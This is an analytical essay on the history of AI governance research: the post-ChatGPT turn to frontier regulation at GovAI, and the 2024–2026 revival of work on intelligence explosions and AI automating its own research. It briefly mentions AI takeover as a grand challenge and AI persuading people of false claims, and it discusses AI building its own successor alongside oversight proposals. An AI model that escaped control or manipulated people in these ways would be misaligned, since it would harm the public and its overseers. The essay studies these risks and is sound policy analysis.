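| Explanation | When the change should come | What should last |
|---|---|---|
| A policy window after ChatGPT | From the end of 2022 | Proposals officials can adopt soon |
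| Shorter timelines and real systems to study | Gradually, as models improve | Work that is quick, or that researchers can test on existing models |
| Hard questions with few answers | From the start | Themes that ordinary researchers can work on |
| Researchers' new jobs | After each person moves | Whatever the new employer needs |
| Funders' choices and the collapse of FTX | When grants start or stop | Whatever the remaining funders like |
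| The cost of association with longtermism | When critics gain an audience | Themes that make sense without the far future |
| Limits on what company staff publish | From about 2022 | Work outside companies, or work that companies don't mind |

### Practical work before ChatGPT

In 2021 *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* announced that GovAI would leave Oxford. A reader asked whether it would still study the regulation of AI companies, and someone replying for GovAI before its relaunch that October said it would. They described most of its work as "fairly foundational" but said that more of it had offered concrete advice to policymakers in the past one or two years. They attributed this mainly to the field maturing, policymakers increasingly wanting to regulate AI, and some people at GovAI wanting to do more policy-relevant work.

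A participant was already describing the change and giving reasons for it more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The same reply listed the windfall clause as an example of GovAI's policy work, so a turn to policy didn't have to mean abandoning the idea of sharing profits.

*GovAI Annual Report 2021* then proposed expanding GovAI's policy development and helping to close the gap between research and policy. Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, according to 80,000 Hours. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, published on 1 August 2022, Anderljung said the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do "in the next few years". His two colleagues on the team specialised in corporate governance and computing power, which became two of GovAI's main subjects in 2023.

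ChatGPT sped up a change that had already begun at GovAI. These documents all come from GovAI, and other organisations may have changed later.

### The policy window

When ChatGPT attracted political attention in late 2022, organisations worried about frontier AI saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it, according to Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024).

Ben Garfinkel, by then GovAI's director, gave a similar account in its *Annual Report 2023*. He wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform the world. He said governments and companies felt pressure to act but were still unsure what to do, and there were few concrete proposals. He added that GovAI had, in many ways, been preparing for this moment for years.

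An official in that position can use a draft rule on testing models. She can't do much with a list of open questions about how to govern superintelligence. The window should therefore have drawn researchers towards subjects with a proposal attached, and GovAI's publications fit this fairly well. Its full list for January 2023 to March 2024 has 37 reports and papers, many of them about computing power, audits and risk management. Judging by their titles, five concern the older themes: three by Korinek and co-authors on the economics of advanced AI, one by Ho and colleagues on international institutions, and Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*

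GovAI's list for 2021 also had five papers on the older themes, but out of 24. Their share therefore fell from 21 to 14 per cent while their number stayed the same, although the later list covers three more months. During the window, GovAI seems mostly to have added new work to the old.

Leicht thinks safety advocates pushed for binding rules too early, because rules against dangers that don't exist yet have immediate drawbacks and bring benefits only later, if at all. Some decision-makers also got an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. When evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility. He would have put more effort into government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which built expertise and provoked much less opposition.

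Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if AI might jump ahead without much warning, and that people who thought this was their only chance arguably should have pushed harder. That belief would also have been a good reason to put aside anything slow. He doesn't say that anyone dropped the older themes for this reason, but it plausibly links the policy window to people's expectations about AI.

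His pessimism about legislation has proved only partly right. He counted the failure of California's SB 1047 among the movement's defeats, but the state passed SB 53 the following year. The turn to practical work also lasted longer than the window he described. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI takes for granted that AI is transforming the world and asks how decision-makers can steer the change.

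### Real systems and shorter timelines

In 2018 researchers had no general-purpose model worth testing for dangerous capabilities. By February 2021, people in GovAI's network had helped write a paper on what large language models could do and how they might affect society. GovAI's list for 2023 includes a study of using such models for spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to each victim) and another on evaluating models for extreme risks.

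Improvements in AI models explain the change's gradual start better than the policy window does, and they also explain why so much of the new work was about developers and their models. Researchers could now try something and get a result, which had rarely been possible with what Flynn called a ball of fuzz.

Shorter timelines explain the narrowing less well, because they should have made some older themes more urgent. A windfall clause costs a company least if it signs early, so someone who now expected AGI in ten years rather than forty had good reason to start collecting signatures. They might also have wanted to work out quickly what institutions a world with AGI would need.

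Short timelines could still have hurt work that takes years. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." But he was using a hypothetical example to explain why safety researchers avoid academic papers. It doesn't show that anyone gave up ideal governance for frontier regulation.

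### Hard questions with few answers

Flynn complained in 2017 that the field's main questions were too tangled for most people to work on, and Muehlhauser was still complaining about a lack of strategic clarity in 2021. This lack of clarity is the only explanation that starts early enough to account for the neglect of ideal governance, which had hardly any researchers even in 2018.

This explanation also fits some of the work that continued through 2023. Economists could study wages under transformative AI with the ordinary tools of economics, and game theorists could add luck or extra rounds to a race model. Researchers had no equally ready method for deciding how much autonomy humanity should give up for security.

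The windfall clause doesn't fit this explanation, because it faded despite being about as disentangled as any of the older themes. It was already a detailed proposal, and lawyers could study its remaining problems.

### Where the people went

*The Windfall Clause* had six authors, and by July 2023 at least four of them had left GovAI. O'Keefe was the first to leave, or among the first, since the report already gives an OpenAI email address for him. Leung still had a GovAI address in the report, but Anderljung and colleagues list her at OpenAI in 2023, and she later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute. Flynn had been GovAI's founding assistant director. He went on to work at CSET on national security and technology law, including chip export controls, according to his page on CSET's site.

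Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021. A fifth author, Garfinkel, stayed but took over running GovAI, which probably left him little time for the details of corporate law.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours why he joined DeepMind. He was already informally advising its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could have more effect inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced. He had concluded from history that a lot can depend on who is present at a crucial moment and what ideas they bring. His move also helps to explain why GovAI left Oxford. Sandberg blamed the faculty's restrictions in general, while GovAI's announcement attributes the departure to one in particular, that the university wouldn't let Dafoe hold both jobs.

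His team at Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities, manages extreme risks from them, and advises on regulation. It also has a group that plans for AGI, so the job left some room for older questions.

Job changes explain the timing of the windfall clause's decline better than ChatGPT's release does, but they were partly an effect of the same shift in priorities. Dafoe moved because he had already decided that influencing particular decisions was more valuable than building a research group from outside. Anderljung changed his focus without leaving GovAI. Other departures came too late to have started the shift. Two staff members went to Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who led much of the work on computing power, went to RAND, all in 2023 or early 2024.

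The reader who questioned GovAI in 2021 worried that companies might steer its research, because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price could suffer from regulation. GovAI hadn't yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but expected to keep people with a clear conflict of interest out of the relevant decisions. Company ties didn't stop its researchers from supporting regulation, since two years later they and company staff jointly proposed licences for frontier models. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that those ties influenced which policies the researchers favoured. Licensing restricts what companies may release but can protect the largest of them from competition, whereas a windfall clause takes their money.

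### Funders and FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The two events were less than three weeks apart, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at what researchers did the following year.

FTX's collapse clearly didn't leave GovAI short of money. GovAI raised $3.8 million around the time it left Oxford, and FTX is not among the donors it thanked. In 2023 it spent $3.9 million and doubled the number of its fellowships, and by May 2024 it had 25 staff. The collapse may have hurt independent researchers and small projects more, and they are the most likely to work on an unfashionable subject, but this is a guess.

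Dependence on one funder could also have narrowed the agenda. Open Philanthropy is the only large donor that GovAI named for both 2021 and 2023, and it was about to promise enough to cover most of GovAI's costs for two more years. Researchers who rely on one foundation may guess what it wants without being told. Transformer similarly complains that, across AI safety as a whole, a tight circle of funders and researchers can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

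However, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI both helped pay for the windfall clause report. Muehlhauser's programme at Open Philanthropy was short of good projects rather than money, and was still looking for better strategic research in late 2022. There appears to be no public record of a funder asking anyone to drop an older theme.

### Longtermism and its critics

By the end of 2022, a connection with effective altruism could embarrass an organisation that wanted to advise governments. If researchers were trying to avoid this embarrassment, they would probably have stopped talking about the far future and kept the themes that didn't depend on it.

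Their language did change. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI spoke of supporting "the longtermist AI governance community". In the opening note for 2023, Garfinkel didn't use the word "longtermist" and wrote instead about AI's "lasting impact". *Frontier AI Regulation* made its case in terms of public safety. But anyone writing for ministers would probably choose such words, and GovAI didn't rush to leave its effective altruist sponsor, Effective Ventures. It stayed until 2024, and said it was leaving to build a global presence and deepen its partnerships.

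In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make a serious argument against the way longtermists compare present and future harms. If a grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, and the future could otherwise contain 10<sup>16</sup> people, its expected value is ten million lives, more than any hospital is likely to save. Müller and Spielkamp say that such probabilities are only experts' opinions about something unprecedented, and that the arithmetic hides this. The calculation also leaves no place for a right that nobody may violate, whatever the benefit.

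These critics also argue that longtermists favour dangers that are easy to model. They suggest that human rights violations might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They think this path to catastrophe is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets far less attention. They would rather spend the effort on work such as assessing how particular AI systems affect people's fundamental rights.

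The point about false precision is good, but the charge of neglecting democracy applies less well to Dafoe's agenda, which listed robust totalitarianism among its four sources of catastrophe and didn't rely on calculations about trillions of future people.

The critics' case has two problems as an explanation of the narrowing, though. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in 2025 or later, after the narrowing, and complained that speculation about AGI was still getting too much money and attention. Their objections also apply to much of frontier regulation, which concerns dangers that had not yet appeared. If critics had decided which themes survived, benefit sharing should have done well, because it is about power and fairness and would matter even to people who care only about the present.

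### What company staff may publish

According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish and post online in about 2022, as they turned research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewing papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

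The restrictions could have discouraged O'Keefe or Leung from returning to the windfall clause. Nobody has said that they did, and a decision not to write a paper leaves no evidence. The restrictions also could not have affected people who stayed at GovAI or in universities.

Company staff also kept publishing on some older themes. After joining DeepMind, Dafoe co-wrote a model of AI races in 2022 and the paper on international institutions in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* had four authors who listed OpenAI among their affiliations and two who listed Google DeepMind. The companies' reviewers may have approved that paper because it suited the companies, but they evidently didn't forbid the subject.

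### Why the economics of AI lasted and the windfall clause didn't

Researchers at GovAI worked on both the windfall clause and shared prosperity, the latter led by Korinek. Both topics concern who will gain from advanced AI, and work on both seemed to be going well in 2021. Two years later, Korinek was still publishing on the subject and giving evidence to the Senate, while hardly anyone was working on the clause. Factors that applied equally to both, such as longtermism's bad name or a general loss of interest in who gets the money, can't explain the difference.

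Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, could publish in economics journals and find co-authors outside the field. He didn't have to choose between the old agenda and the new one, since he also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Most of the people who proposed the clause had taken jobs elsewhere, and no academic discipline gave researchers a reason to take it over. Its next step also depended on the directors of a few AI companies, who could end the project by not signing.

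## Why did research on the intelligence explosion and the world after AGI revive from 2024?

In 2023, Tom Davidson published his model of how quickly AI might take over human work, so the subject never quite disappeared while attention moved to frontier regulation. The revival began with forecasts in 2024 and grew as AI systems started to do some AI research themselves. In September 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* called on heads of government to prepare for the possibility that years of AI progress will happen in months or less. The paper has 22 authors, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

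### From Good's argument to a growth model

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965, writing that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an explosion is not certain. Better machines can do more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research outweighs the growing difficulty.

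Suppose AI does all the research at a company that never buys another chip. When its software becomes twice as good, its AI researchers can do twice as much. If new ideas have also become harder to find, so that each unit of effort brings half as much progress, the two effects cancel out and the software keeps improving at the same rate. If each unit brings a little over 57 per cent as much, the software improves about 15 per cent faster.

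In symbols, with *S* for the level of the software and *c* for a constant, this second case is

growth rate = *c* × *S*<sup>0.2</sup>.

Since 2<sup>0.2</sup> is about 1.15, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. The total time for all the doublings that could ever happen is 1 + 0.87 + 0.87<sup>2</sup> and so on, which adds up to only about 7.7 years. A small change in the exponent makes a big difference:

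| Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years |
| 0 | Just as long | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |

No real software becomes infinitely good after 7.7 years, so the formula has to fail at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives one reason, which is that each trip around the loop, from one generation of AI to the next, takes time. In the example, the nineteenth doubling would take about a month. If training and testing a new generation also takes a month, the software might improve by a larger factor every month, but it could not become infinitely good by any particular date. Ord thinks this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, has received too little attention.

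### What are the returns to AI research?

Researchers often describe the balance between effort and difficulty with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the example, *r* is 1.25.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded from past software improvements that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), also from Forethought, estimated a roughly even chance that it would. GovAI's paper makes a somewhat stronger claim. According to the Chinese journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, it cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and calculates that full automation could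 make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The worked example gives a slower result than the estimate in GovAI's paper. If software efficiency initially triples every year (doubling about every seven and a half months), as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then with an exponent of 0.2 progress would take more than four years to become ten times as fast. GovAI's estimate is therefore presumably based on higher returns, or on a jump in speed when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people.

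These estimates are also not fully independent. The forum post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains that two of Forethought's main studies draw heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI and his colleagues. If those estimates are too high, both studies probably overestimate acceleration.

### What could slow the loop down?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. An attempt to measure how well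 extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments was inconclusive.

Some discoveries help only in very large training runs, so a company with new algorithms may still have to wait for more chips. Data could run short too, because some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data.

The least automated part of the work can also limit the speed of the whole. If training has two steps that take equally long, and AI makes one a thousand times as fast but can't speed up the other, training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end once AI has exhausted the improvements it is good at finding.

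*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argued that limits on how much work researchers can do in parallel might delay an intelligence explosion even after AI automates all research. For example, a second team can't start an experiment early if it depends on the result of one that is still running.

These limits may not hold. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration and that the evidence for the limits is not overwhelming.

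### A century in a decade

Forethought also asked what very rapid progress would do to the rest of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down. The forum post announcing their paper presents it as the high-level agenda for Forethought's work.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" makes an argument that doesn't depend on AI improving its own software. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold. This is because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and each unit of that power does about ten times as much work. At that rate, AI that did 1 per cent as much research as people would do about 25 per cent as much a year later, and about six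 times as much as people the year after that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model what it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work, they find that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and there is no feedback loop, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

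The argument is still weakest on experiments. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI researchers design it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly, and that simulations could replace some experiments. But a century of progress concentrated in those fields would differ from the last century's, which also included antibiotics and jet aircraft, and it might produce new cyberweapons long before new medicines.

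"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the political problem with a thought experiment in which the events of the century after 1925 happen within ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people think no faster than before, and elections come no more often because constitutions set their dates.

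MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hardest decisions of such a period "grand challenges". AI takeover is one, and they think it deserves more attention than it gets. But they reject the view that everything depends on solving that one problem, because other challenges come from what people might do with AI that works as intended:

- A country could build insect-sized armed drones in secret. One for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
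- The first country or company to industrialise space could take so many resources that it dominates everyone else without fighting.
- A regime could staff its army and civil service with AI whose loyalty never wavers, and might then last for centuries.
- Legislators would have to decide whether digital beings can own property, vote or refuse to work, probably before anyone knows which of them are conscious.
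- AI could argue so well for false claims that people stop listening to good arguments too.

They include opportunities as well, such as shared wealth and AI negotiators that find agreements between rivals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a superintelligence that shares our values could solve some of these problems, but others would arrive before it did. Some solutions may also be available only before the superintelligence exists. For example, countries might agree to share power while nobody knows who will have the most, but whichever country ended up with the most would have little reason to agree afterwards. Dafoe and "The Windfall Clause" made the same argument about wealth.

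Some of the preparations they propose could start much sooner than others. Governments could spread data centres among democracies and remove rules that stop officials from using advanced AI. Lawyers could begin drafting rules for property in space. Keeping irresponsible people out of the top jobs in politics and AI companies would also be useful, but people have long struggled to do this in politics.

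### Where the research is happening

Several researchers from the older field now work on these questions. Dafoe co-wrote the June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Anderljung, who led the paper on frontier regulation, has co-written one on measuring how far AI has automated AI research. Korinek and Davidson helped write an April 2026 study of when such automation would produce explosive growth.

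The subject has also spread beyond them. In July 2025 several people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* helped organise a workshop in Vancouver on what a stable civilisation after AGI might look like. A major machine learning conference included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme. People use that term for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that builds its successor alone, so not everyone who works on it has an intelligence explosion in mind.

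AI companies are funding some of this research while also trying to build the systems it covers. Anthropic has an institute that studies the effects of self-improving AI and how companies could verify a slowdown. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead work on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

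### What AI companies have measured

The most detailed public account of AI doing AI research is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark and Marina Favaro published in June 2026. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

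Claude does best when somebody else sets a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

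Anthropic's evidence about judgment is weaker. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude can often improve on a bad decision, but it doesn't yet choose as well as a good researcher.

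GovAI's paper cites more recent figures. By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its products are powerful, although it published many of the caveats itself.

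AI models have achieved less impressive results in tests outside the companies. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors' 82 improvements had cut the training time to a thirty-third of the original, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. It gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Results were better in Anthropic's speed test, probably in part because its starting code left far more to improve.

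### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress can already keep accelerating without any increase in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The effect of better AI on research therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

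The latest Claude model in the analysis scored 16 points more than the one Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent for each point. To meet the threshold, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

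This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research (*r*). If it were 1.9, the top of the range in GovAI's paper, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent a point, and a fourfold gain would just meet it. But a fourfold gain is probably too high an estimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling over 16 points comes to only about 4 per cent a point. The available numbers therefore still suggest that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026.

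Cunningham and colleagues measured how much AI was helping people, so their results are much weaker evidence of what would happen if AI could do all the research. The estimates in GovAI's paper describe what might follow such full automation. Someone can consistently believe that the loop is too weak today but would be strong enough without people in it. Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

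More data might not settle the argument. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, partly because researchers start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI did 50 per cent of a company's research next year and models improved no faster than before, someone who expects an explosion could say the other 50 per cent was still holding progress back, and a sceptic could say it always would.

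### Why the subject came back

Better AI, the obvious explanation, doesn't fit the beginning of the revival very well. Aschenbrenner predicted automated researchers in June 2024, and MacAskill and Moorhouse published their paper in March 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. The early work relied on extrapolation from benchmarks and the growth in computing power.

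The later growth of the subject fits much better. Coding agents spread during 2025, and in 2026 companies began to publish figures about their own research. Hinton gave much the same account in October 2026, when, according to 董, he said the idea was old but many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. That could explain why scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a paper on a subject that had mostly interested philosophers and a few economists.

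The old models also became easier to use. In 2018, an economist could write down a condition for explosive growth but had no numbers to put into it. Cunningham and colleagues could roughly estimate most of the numbers in theirs and give companies a list of the missing ones. This is close to what Flynn wanted from disentanglement research, although the most useful step was probably for companies to release data.

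### Has it changed any policy?

Governments had noticed the danger before most of the 2026 evidence appeared. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that a White House national security memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act both identify automated AI research as a concern. But no country appears to have passed a law that limits how fast a company may automate its AI research.

GovAI's paper proposes rules that would go much further. According to the Greek site InfoCom, it calls for auditors inside the leading companies. Companies would have to report how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, and when they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. Regulators could also limit the pace of improvement or stop a dangerous experiment. The paper also calls for emergency plans to be ready before an acceleration begins. Its authors signed in a personal capacity,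 so it doesn't commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to any of this.

The clearest effect so far has been on what companies say and promise. In June Anthropic said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a much better model to build the next one is short but directly targets the feedback loop.

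The American government has been more willing to act on other dangers. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

Some researchers want governments to prepare without first deciding who is right about an intelligence explosion. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better security for models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that governments need years to build this capacity, so those that wait for clear evidence will probably start too late. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND has made a similar case for a "Freedom of Action" strategy,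 in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open.

Winter and Bullock start from the same uncertainty as Flynn but give almost the opposite advice. Rather than wait, they want governments to build the means to act in either direction. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, which seems optimistic if the measures include compulsory tests before release. A government that can inspect and stop any AI project also needs limits on its own power, particularly if AI might help those in charge stay in power.
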